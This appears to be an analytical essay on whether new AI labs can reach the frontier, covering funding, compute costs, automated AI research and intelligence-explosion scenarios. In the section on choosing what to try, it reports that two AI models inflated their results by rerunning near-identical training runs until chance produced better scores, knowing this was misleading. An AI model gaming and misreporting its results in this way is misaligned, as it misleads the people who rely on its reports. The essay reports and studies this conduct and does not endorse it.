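Jeff Dean, one of Google's best-known engineers, left to found Discovery Loop in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. On 2 December the company announced a $1.2 billion seed round led by Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures, according to EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026). It had 43 staff, so investors put in about $28 million per employee. The company didn't disclose its valuation, but in September it was planning to raise $1 billion at a valuation of about $10 billion.

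Discovery Loop wants AI agents to run experiments, study the results and use them to improve its models and infrastructure. It is starting with fields in which software can test ideas, such as machine learning and chip design. The company reports more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, but that number means little unless we know how much improvement each loop produced. It has shown early results to a few companies. It has released no model and announced no large compute agreement, and none of its founders is known to have left. The company is four months old, and so far we know what investors will pay for this team but almost nothing about whether its approach works.

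### Valuations that help to recruit

Leonis describes a neolab's valuation, which has little to do with its sales, as a tool for building the business, above all by hiring. A senior researcher at OpenAI or DeepMind may have a retention offer worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A start-up valued at $12 billion can match a $120 million offer with 1% of its shares, while one valued at $1 billion would have to give up 12%.

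A famous recruit or a large compute agreement can raise a lab's valuation, which makes the next recruit easier to hire. Leonis guesses that only a few thousand people could credibly lead a training run near the frontier, so investors are partly bidding for them. But the shares are worth $120 million only if someone will eventually pay that price. Thinking Machines' failed funding round shows how uncertain the price can be. Within a year, the company's possible valuation ranged from $12 billion to $50 billion, with little public change in its research.

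### Money in stages, and suppliers who invest

Investors can limit their risk by paying in stages. Biotechnology start-ups, which like neolabs raise money years before they have a product, often get more funding when a drug passes the next phase of clinical trials. Neolabs have no similar outside test, and their technical milestones are mostly private and hard to compare.

A chip supplier that invests in a lab can instead pay in stages as the lab installs its chips. In 2025 Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI deployed 10 gigawatts of its systems. That is up to $10 billion per gigawatt, about a quarter of the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. OpenAI is an incumbent, but Nvidia has also invested in SSI and Thinking Machines. It may pay them on a similar schedule, though it hasn't published the terms. Under such a deal, a lab has less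 cash on hand than the announced total, and it receives each payment for installing more chips, whether or not its research is succeeding.

Nvidia has invested in 34 of Leonis's 119 labs, more than any venture firm. According to Radical, compute typically makes up well over half of a neolab's spending, so much of this money can return to Nvidia. Globes expects SSI to repay Nvidia's investment by buying its processors. The money can also return indirectly, through a company that rents out Nvidia chips. Reflection, a lab that develops open models, received $800 million from Nvidia and will pay SpaceX $150 million a month until 2029 to rent Nvidia chips, according to Rallies' *Nvidia Backs Reflection in $150M/Month SpaceXAI Deal and Unveils Robotics Safety System*. At the full rate, Nvidia's investment would cover just over five months of rent.

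As with Amazon's money for Anthropic, this is real financing, but a supplier can justify paying more for a share of a neolab than a venture fund would, because it also profits from what it sells the lab. An investment from Nvidia is therefore weaker evidence of a lab's prospects than the same sum from an investor with nothing to sell, even though Nvidia examined SSI's secret research before investing. Radical argues that guaranteed compute over several years is now scarcer than money. If so, chip makers and cloud companies have considerable influence over who gets to enter.

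### How good the idea would have to be

No lab founded since 2024 appears to have released a frontier model. This isn't conclusive, since most of them are very young and SSI has chosen to stay silent. But SSI has had 30 months, longer than the roughly 17 months xAI took to reach the top three.

The neolabs' budgets look small next to an incumbent's. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $10 billion, or about $109 million a day.

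| | Raised, in billions of dollars | Days of Anthropic's compute bill |
|---|---|---|
| SSI | 8–12 | 73–110 |
| Thinking Machines, seed round | 2 | 18 |
| Discovery Loop | 1.2 | 11 |
| All neolabs pursuing general intelligence (Radical) | 15 | 138 |

This comparison is somewhat unfair, because Anthropic's bill includes serving its customers. Its research compute cost an estimated $4.1 billion in 2025. SSI, the best-funded neolab, could have paid for two or three years at that rate, but the other neolabs have far less money than Anthropic spent on research a year ago.

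A better method could make up for less compute. A new lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute would need a method ten times as efficient to match them. Thinking Machines would have roughly a tenth of OpenAI's compute in 2027 if both companies meet their plans. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold gain equals about 15 months of the whole field's progress (log 10 ÷ log 6, in years). Researchers have made advances this large. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer was up to 29 times as compute-efficient as the LSTM.

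A small team would find it harder to keep such an advance to itself. NEA's *The AI Neolab Wild West* argues that developers of open-weight models have reproduced every architectural advance of the past three years. NEA, a venture firm, is not entirely sceptical of neolabs, since it has invested in one, Noeri, which raised $110 million in November 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*). But its point about copying applies even more strongly to the incumbents. A leader that learned of the method could use it with ten times the compute, and if the method resembled the Transformer, the method's advantage would grow with scale. The entrant would then have only a few months to turn its lead into customers or capital.

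This makes SSI's secrecy look sensible, but secrecy only works while people stay, because those who leave, as some did at Thinking Machines, can take a lab's ideas to its rivals. Incumbents might still find some methods hard to adopt, for instance because the methods need different data or a rebuilt product. A neolab with such a method would have more time before incumbents copied it.

### The labs that larger firms absorbed

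Larger firms hired staff away from Inflection, Adept and Character.ai in 2024, and none of the three reached the frontier. Leonis finds these cases somewhat reassuring, because a strong team keeps its value even when its company can't survive alone. It also cites the German software company SAP's purchase of Prior Labs as a sign that successful research attracts buyers.

Radical is less sure that investors can take comfort in the prospect of a larger firm absorbing a neolab. It considers this the middling outcome and warns that some of these deals may return little to shareholders. The number of likely buyers is also shrinking, and regulators are paying more attention. Absorption usually weakens competition too, because researchers who might have challenged an incumbent end up working for one. SSI has so far remained independent and reportedly turned down an offer from Meta.

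Investors can accept these odds because one success could pay for many failures. Leonis gives the example of a superintelligence lab valued at $32 billion that needs another $15 billion before it can sell anything. If it eventually became worth $100 billion, today's investors would make about 2.5 times their money. If it matched Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, the same arithmetic gives a return of about 24 times. An investor would then break even with a one-in-24 chance of success, but would need somewhat better odds if the lab had to sell more shares along the way. Investors can therefore put billions of dollars into neolabs even if they expect nearly all of the labs to fail.

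### Anthropic also began small

Defenders of neolabs reply that critics could have said the same about Anthropic. Radical calls OpenAI and Anthropic "existence proofs" that a new team can reach the frontier, and notes that together they raised only $5.3 billion in the seven years before ChatGPT.

The reply is partly right. Anthropic's first large round, of $124 million, would have paid for about three final training runs at GPT-4's estimated cost of $40 million. Discovery Loop's seed round would pay for eight runs of 10^26 operations each, more than most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed. By that measure, the new labs start out richer than Anthropic did. But they don't have enough money for the other costs of developing a model, especially the experiments needed to decide what to train.

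Anthropic is a poor example of a new idea beating a larger budget, because its founders carried on with the method they had used at OpenAI. They succeeded by using their experience at a time when a new lab could still afford to do what the leaders were doing. Today's founders often have that experience too (more than 40 came from DeepMind alone, by Radical's count), but they can't afford to repeat Anthropic's strategy at the leaders' current scale, so they need a new idea to work.

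## The view that costs will rise until AI can build AI, then collapse

On this view, the cost of founding a frontier lab will keep rising until AI can build AI, and will then collapse. A neolab now has to recruit scarce researchers before it can test its idea, and it pays them in shares worth millions of dollars. AI may eventually be able to do their work. If AI that capable then gets cheaper, as earlier levels of AI have, a newcomer could rent or download it instead of hiring researchers away from OpenAI or Anthropic.

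The argument has five steps:

1. Each new frontier costs more to reach than the last.
2. At some level of capability, the threshold, AI can do most of the research and engineering that a lab now pays people for.
3. Reaching the threshold then gets cheaper every year, as it has for earlier levels.
4. Anyone can rent a threshold-level model cheaply or download one.
5. Newcomers no longer need scarce experts, so the cost of entry collapses.

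The threshold matters because, once a model is above it, a fall in that model's price would also lower the price of the expertise needed to build the next one. Cheap old models are usually little help to a lab trying to catch up. For example, cheap copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, were no use to anyone trying to build GPT-4.

### Which steps have already happened

The first step describes the past decade well, with the cost of frontier training runs growing 2.4-fold a year by Epoch AI's estimate.

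Good evidence also supports the third step, at least for earlier levels of AI. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report that training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. For language models, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

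The fourth step has happened for models that are a few months old, since open-weight developers keep publishing rough equivalents of them. Renting a model has also become cheaper. According to the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, though it's unclear whether such rapid falls will continue. This price may matter more to an entrant than the cost of training, because a lab that rents models to do its research doesn't have to train them. But a lab whose model had just crossed the threshold could refuse to rent it to competitors, so the fourth step is still a forecast for the models that matter most.

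The second step is also a forecast. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, sees at least a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 (Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*). He thinks AI can already do much of the engineering, perhaps all of it, but is less sure that it can do the research. He argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling a system up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so an AI could improve itself without radical ideas, though more slowly than with them. Clark expects the first demonstrations to use smaller models, because frontier models cost far more and need many people to build them. A group of 22 researchers that includes Clark, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expects AI to take over most AI research work within a few years (Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What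 if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*).

The fifth step is an inference, and it is too strong. Staff and everything else besides compute made up about 42% of Anthropic's spending in 2025, so even if its researchers had cost nothing, more than half of that spending would have remained. AI researchers wouldn't be free either, because they run on compute. The argument is stronger when applied to expertise, the other barrier Amodei described. If a new lab could rent that expertise, its investors would still have to risk the money, but they would have much less reason to doubt the lab's competence.

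### Amodei's version

Amodei raised a short version of this argument in his interview with Patel, as an objection to his own forecast of three or four firms. If AI models can make AI models, he said, that ability could spread throughout the economy. But he thought this would mean "commoditizing the whole economy at once", not just AI labs losing their advantage. (Products become commodities when they are so alike that sellers can compete only on price.) Anyone could then build anything, and no business would have lasting protection from competitors. Amodei wondered whether this might be the "end state", but placed it well after what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", which he gave a 90% chance of arriving within ten years.

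Industries may not all lose their protection at the same time. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first work that AI automates. The work is done mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success, and the labs have a strong incentive to automate it and unmatched data on how their own staff work. A drug company would still have its factories and clinical trials after AI labs had lost most of the advantage of their expertise. If several labs' automated researchers also arrived at similar methods, using similar chips and data, customers would have little reason to prefer one model to another. The labs could then end up in a price war like the one in 2024, with no way to earn back the cost of training.

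### Two meanings of "collapse"

A collapse in cost could make it cheap to match either the model that first crossed the threshold or whichever model is leading at the time. Only the second would make it cheap to found a frontier lab, because a frontier lab has to be near the best level anyone has reached.

A distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) helps explain the difference. When AI systems learn more from the same data, a given level of performance becomes available to more people (the access effect), and everyone can get better performance from the data they already have (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues applied the same idea to money spent on compute. The access effect makes the threshold model cheap, but the performance effect helps the biggest spenders too, so they reach each new capability first and stay ahead even as their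 old models become cheap to copy.

Pilz and colleagues describe one situation in which followers do catch up, when the leaders reach a performance ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more on them would gain almost nothing. A ceiling can also be practical, when a model keeps improving but its users no longer benefit. Amodei told Patel that chatbots are already close to this point for the average consumer, though he blamed the product, not the models. In other markets a ceiling may never matter, because a trading firm or a lawyer gains from having a slightly better model than the other side, however good both models are.

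### One possible path in numbers

Suppose that the largest training run costs $1 billion at the start of 2027 and that this cost grows 2.4-fold a year. Suppose also that at the start of 2029 a lab has a model that can build AI, which roughly fits Clark's forecast. The cost of matching that model then falls 8.1-fold a year, because each year better methods cut the number of operations needed sixfold and a dollar buys 1.35 times as many operations.

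| Start of year | Frontier run, if leaders keep advancing | Frontier run, if leaders stop advancing in 2031 | Run that matches the 2029 threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion | – |
| 2028 | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion | – |
| 2029 | $5.8 billion | $5.8 billion | $5.8 billion |
| 2030 | $14 billion | $14 billion | $710 million |
| 2031 | $33 billion | $33 billion | $88 million |
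| 2032 | $80 billion | $4.1 billion | $11 million |
| 2033 | $191 billion | $510 million | $1.3 million |

By 2033, matching the original threshold model would cost $1.3 million. It would still be cheap if progress were much slower. The 700-fold gain for GPT-2 averages about 2.5-fold a year, well below the sixfold average that Ho and colleagues estimated for more capable models. At 2.5-fold a year, the 2033 run would cost about $41 million, or 2% of Thinking Machines' seed round. It therefore seems fairly safe to say that the threshold model will become cheap, provided that someone reaches the threshold and progress continues at anything like its past pace.

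The leaders benefit from the same improvements in methods and chips, but in the second column their costs keep rising because they keep building more ambitious models:

frontier cost next year = frontier cost this year × advance ÷ cheapening

The advance is the factor by which the cost of a frontier model would grow each year if methods and chips stayed the same. The cheapening is the 8.1-fold yearly fall in the cost of a fixed level of capability. Dividing the advance by the cheapening gives the yearly change in the cost of the frontier, so a 2.4-fold rise requires an advance of about 19-fold a year. The cost falls only when the advance is below 8.1-fold. With a fourfold advance, for instance, it would halve every year. In the third column, the leaders stop advancing at the start of 2031, and a frontier run costs less than $1 billion again within about 20 months.

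The cost of reaching the frontier will fall only if the leading labs slow down, either because they have reached a ceiling or because a government or an international agreement has stopped them. Even if spending on training levels off, as Amodei expects, a lab with a flat budget would still get 8.1 times as much for its money each year, so its models would keep improving and matching them would cost as much as before. Faster progress in algorithms wouldn't lower the cost either, as long as the leaders used the savings to build better models.

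The third column probably shows the cost falling too fast. Its figures are based on methods improving at the same rate after the leaders stopped, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that algorithmic progress has so far depended on labs using more and more compute. Leaders that had reached a ceiling would also have less reason to pay for research. The table covers only final training runs. A lab that spent the same proportion of its compute budget on experiments as OpenAI did in 2024 would need about ten times these sums.

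Followers would also need time to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that starts six months behind. It progresses through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up what the leader already knows:

follower's progress = own research + 0.106 × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The follower closes about a tenth of the gap each month by learning from the leader, so it learns less as it gets closer. Gan chose the numbers to fit a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the follower takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. This requires 81% of the follower's initial progress to come from what it learns from the leader. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. These numbers are assumptions about one scenario, not measurements,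 but they suggest that a six-month lag could take more than six months to close even if the leader stops.

### The first lab across the threshold may pull away

In the opposing scenario, the first lab to cross the threshold uses its AI researchers to build its own next model instead of selling their services. That model is better at research, so the one after it arrives sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. By the time the threshold model was cheap, the leader could be so far ahead that owning a copy would help little.

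Eth and Davidson (2025) make the fullest argument that this could happen quickly, in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They assume that the supply of chips stays fixed and ask whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating. Software matters for speed because a lab can use an improved model almost immediately, while better chips have to be manufactured first. They conclude that the first systems able to do all of AI research could plausibly produce dramatically better ones within months.

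One reason is the number of AI researchers a lab could run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours, roughly a day's work for a human researcher. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, but even 2 million is far more than the few thousand that a frontier lab employs. The calculation assumes that an expert AI researcher would need no more computing power than today's models.

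A larger workforce makes progress faster, but for progress to keep accelerating, the workforce has to grow faster than ideas get harder to find. Let A be the quality of a lab's software, measured by how much capability it gets from a given amount of compute. If AI does all the research, Chan and colleagues assume that the lab's effective research workforce grows in proportion to A. This gives:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

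Here λ is how strongly progress responds to extra research labour, β is how quickly ideas get harder to find, and c is a constant. Researchers usually combine λ and β as r = λ/β. If r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and if r is below 1, progress gradually slows.

Chan and colleagues take their values from a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of three areas of AI research, in which λ averaged 1.40 and β averaged 1.01. With these values, each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as today.

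Suppose, using the same numbers, that a second lab has as much compute as the leader and follows the same path six months later, but learns nothing from the leader. When the leader crosses the threshold, its software is about 2.5 times as good as the follower's, so the follower would need about 2.5 times the leader's compute to match its current model. That multiple rises to five after a year and to about 50 after 17 months, even though the follower is still exactly six months behind. In this scenario, the cost of reaching the frontier rises fastest after AI can build AI.

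*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives this widening gap as a reason to expect one winner to take everything. Pilz and colleagues (2023) also allowed for it in a footnote, noting that leaders might use automated workers to further improve their own efficiency. Some people hold a stronger version, that once AI does the research, any gap between the leader and the rest must grow at an increasing rate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes this as part of a "dominance doctrine". The stronger version goes too far, because followers can learn from leaders and the leader's progress may not keep accelerating.

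### What could hold the leader back

The evidence that r is above 1 is weak. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals for two of the three areas extend below 1, in one case to 0.38. The estimates may be too high, because the data come from years when compute was growing rapidly and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have been possible only because they had more chips. They could also be too low, because they mostly leave out gains from post-training.

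The need for experiments could also prevent an explosion. The limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't keep progress accelerating if labs have to run bigger experiments as their models grow, but might if small experiments can show what will work at a large scale. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Physical work, such as making better chips, would also slow the process, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026).

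Training also takes time, currently three months or more for a large run. Ord shows that if the time an AI needs to build its successor stays fixed, capability can't shoot up towards infinity by any particular date, however large each improvement is, though progress could still be extremely fast. Shorter generations also put a follower more generations behind. A lab six months behind is two generations behind if each takes three months, but six if each takes one.

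*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how close AI is to an acceleration that could continue without more people or compute. For that to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on what engineers report, the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, and it has been increasing. Two of the paper's authors work at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and they call the estimate very loose (METR (2026)). They list several bottlenecks that could stop an acceleration early, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out an acceleration that is both fast and long. The labs could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers.

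Even a large acceleration in AI research might not improve AI at everything. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) disputes the common assumption that AI would surpass people in every field soon after taking over AI research. The leader's models might get much better at improving training software, for example, without becoming much more useful to a hospital. Customers would then have less reason to pay for the best model, and a follower could compete with the leader without matching its research.

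### A lead first and a collapse later

Much depends on whether the first threshold-level models spread, and they may spread less easily than today's models do. A lab whose research staff were mostly AI would have fewer people who could take its secrets elsewhere, and nobody can distil a model kept for internal use. In Gan's model, a follower takes longer to catch up when less knowledge reaches it from the leader. The leader would give up revenue by keeping its best model to itself, but it might accept that if using the model for research were worth more.

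| | Threshold-level models spread quickly | The first lab keeps them to itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Progress keeps accelerating (r above 1)** | Followers speed up too, but the gap in capability can still widen | The leader pulls away |
| **Progress speeds up once, then slows (r below 1)** | Entrants get cheap expertise and may narrow the gap | The leader gains a temporary advantage |

In all of these outcomes, reaching the frontier stays expensive while the leaders can still improve their models and have a reason to pay for it. It is most affordable for entrants in the bottom-left case, where expertise is cheap, but they still have to match the leaders' spending on compute or find a way to do without it.

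The leader could also pull away first and lose its lead later. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits. If the leader reached those limits, or a point where customers no longer cared about further improvement, followers could start to catch up and the cost of matching the leader would fall. This would fit Amodei's view that the collapse would come much later. But a lab founded today would first have to survive years in which the frontier advanced faster than ever. By then, the leader might have tied customers to its products so firmly that an equally good model would not win them over.

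## Can AI replace the researchers a new lab has to hire?

Cheap AI would make it much easier to found a frontier lab only if it could do the varied work of the lab's first employees. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in developing a frontier model, and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The most important for a new lab are writing and repairing code, running experiments, and choosing which ideas to test. People who have worked at other labs also know of failures there that were never written down.

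The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* expected AI to take over engineering sooner than coming up with ideas, and so far they have been right.

### Engineering and running experiments

Some of the best evidence on engineering comes from a study in which AI agents failed at the research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it has seen before. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, extra money for chips and full web access.

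The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. The only technical fault they couldn't fix was a bug in the software that connected the model to its tools. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators beforehand whether the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors, and nine of the 11 who answered expected that they would.

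METR tracks AI models' "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Clark, it was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the horizon would reach a month of work by about September 2027.

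Those tasks have easily checked answers, and agents seem to do much worse on a lab's ordinary work. In November, OpenAI reported that its agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). That suggests a time horizon of about three hours, a ninth of METR's figure. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but OpenAI's is probably the better guide for a new lab planning how many engineers to hire.

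The results also varied greatly by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. A new lab could therefore use AI for much of the monitoring of its training runs, but it would still need engineers to build the software that serves its model to users.

AI can also do some model training. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from a fairly vague prompt. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI didn't mention Sol's contribution in the 81-page system card, the technical and safety document it published with the models, so it is hard to judge how much of the work Sol did or how many failed attempts came first.

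### Choosing what to try

The two papers that the agents wrote for Kirgis and colleagues were poor. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as conference submissions and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents began well, with hypotheses much like the original authors' first ideas. But they dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults the human experts later found. A good researcher might have started again at that point, but the agents added caveats and carried on. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

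Epoch AI tested more directly whether AI could invent a training technique as good as a recent one, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 chip-hours (about $6,000 of computing at $2 an hour) and no internet access. Each had to develop a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one.

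| Model | Had it seen the SDPO paper? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | No | 2% of SDPO's gain |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably, in training | Best score, but below SDPO's |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably, in training | Tried SDPO, then abandoned it |

Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and the figure falls to 15% when both methods get similar amounts of time. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. The 2% for Fable 5 comes from the full report by Owen (2026), and Owen and Bye treat it as no improvement.

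Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their reasoning shows that they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). A new lab that relied on such agents would have to hire people who could recognise false results, and such people are as scarce as the researchers it was trying to do without.

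Both studies set a high standard. Most human attempts to invent a training method probably fail too, and Epoch AI compared the models with a human attempt that had succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues tested only two questions, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that AI had written the papers. Still, repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model doesn't explain them.

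Newer models seem to have the same weakness. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment, such as designing new tests of AI for its researchers to use. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

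How much this matters to a new lab depends on how it plans to compete. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the labs knows how much frontier development relies on open-ended research and how much on steadily improving a measurable score. Agents are already good at the latter. If Clark is right that most progress comes from scaling systems up and fixing what breaks, a lab that copies a known method could replace a large part of its staff with AI fairly soon. A neolab has less to gain because it needs a new idea, and finding one is what current AI does worst. But its founders usually bring the idea with them, so AI could still reduce the number of engineers they need to test it.

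### What the leaders know and haven't published

A researcher who leaves OpenAI for a start-up knows which promising methods stopped working at large scale. Scientific papers mostly report successes, so a model trained on public text has had little chance to learn this.

Anthropic evidently thinks its private knowledge would help competitors. It let METR study its internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company might say this about anything it wanted to keep private, but METR saw the evidence and says it was important to METR's conclusions.

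Even a published method can be hard to use without experience. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 seem to have memorised details of the SDPO paper, and Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the full text in a separate test. None of the three models matched the paper's result. Either the paper leaves out things its authors knew, or the models lack the skill to get a method working from a description. Either way, an experienced researcher would be worth paying for.

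The same AI may also be more useful to an incumbent than to an entrant, because an incumbent can let it read years of internal code and experiment records. A new lab can give it only published work and what the founders remember.

### How much faster labs work with AI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives detailed figures on the company's own use of AI. Its agents did 3.1 agent-workdays for every day a human researcher worked. The median researcher used over $600 of inference a day, and the top tenth used over $7,000. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

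The spending figures give a rough idea of what an entrant would pay to work in the same way. Researchers must use at least $940 a day on average, because a tenth of them use over $7,000 and another four-tenths use over $600. For 50 researchers working 250 days a year, that comes to at least about $12 million a year, if the lab pays the same prices as OpenAI used in its estimate. The average is probably higher, since Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 a day. But a lab with a billion-dollar seed round could afford even several times $12 million.

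If an agent-workday were worth as much as a human one, the figure of 3.1 would mean that OpenAI had 4.1 times as much research labour. With the same compute, Greenblatt's formula for software progress would then give a speed-up of only about 2.2 times (4.1 to the power 0.55). The gain would be smaller if much of the agents' work were less useful than a person's.

Counts of code and experiments can overstate how much AI speeds up research. If researchers spend half their time coding, making coding instant would at most double their speed. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues similarly that a large increase in Anthropic's code output need not mean an equal increase in its research speed. OpenAI also expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because research has many other bottlenecks.

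Staff surveys don't settle the question either. In May, METR (2026) criticised a survey Anthropic used to assess this risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to estimate how much AI speeds them up.

METR's later assessment relied more on how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. METR spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other labs' models.

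This is the best evidence that AI is speeding up frontier model development, but it is weaker evidence that AI can replace a founding team. Anthropic had thousands of employees choosing the projects and checking the results throughout. An AI system can double a good researcher's productivity without being able to do the job alone.

Accounts also differ on how close the labs' models are to automating research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models Anthropic had by mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to FutureSearch, Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon says the model has not reached Google's thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research. These statements are hard to compare because each company sets its own thresholds.

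### Who gets to use the best models

The labs use their strongest models before anyone else can buy them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's rate of progress hadn't changed much, apart from one jump with its Mythos model. The acceleration becomes clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. If those models are partly responsible for the acceleration, an outside lab would get less help from AI than METR's estimate suggests. Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do.

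Governments can also delay access to new models. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from public use in June 2026 under a US export-control directive. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, but at first only to a limited group of outside partners. By the autumn testers such as Epoch AI were using both models. A delay of a few months is a serious handicap in an industry where followers are often only a few months behind. The lab chooses which companies get early access, and it has little reason to choose a future competitor.

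The leading labs' terms of use are another obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models to develop competing ones. These restrictions clearly cover distillation, but it is less clear how much everyday engineering they cover, such as asking Claude to find a bug in training code. A lab would struggle to detect such use among millions of ordinary programming requests, but it could easily refuse service to a well-known competitor. A start-up whose research depended on a rival's model would therefore be taking a large risk.

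Open-weight models avoid most of these problems. Their developers can't withdraw copies that others have downloaded, and many let people use them to build new models, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. But the best open models are usually three to eight months behind the best public ones. The leaders can handle tasks of about 27 hours on METR's measure. If open models trail by the same three to eight months there, and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, they could handle tasks of roughly 6 to 15 hours, which is still enough for a lot of engineering.

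A new lab can use open models for coding and routine experiments, though they will be worse at this work than its competitors' models. If a developer built a model that could also choose good research directions but kept it private, founding a lab would become cheaper only when someone released an open model with the same ability.

### How small a founding team could be

AI can already take over much of the coding and the running of well-specified experiments. A small group of experienced researchers can probably now do work that would have needed a much larger team in 2023. AI can't yet replace the few people who decide what to test, notice when a result is wrong and know what other labs have tried.

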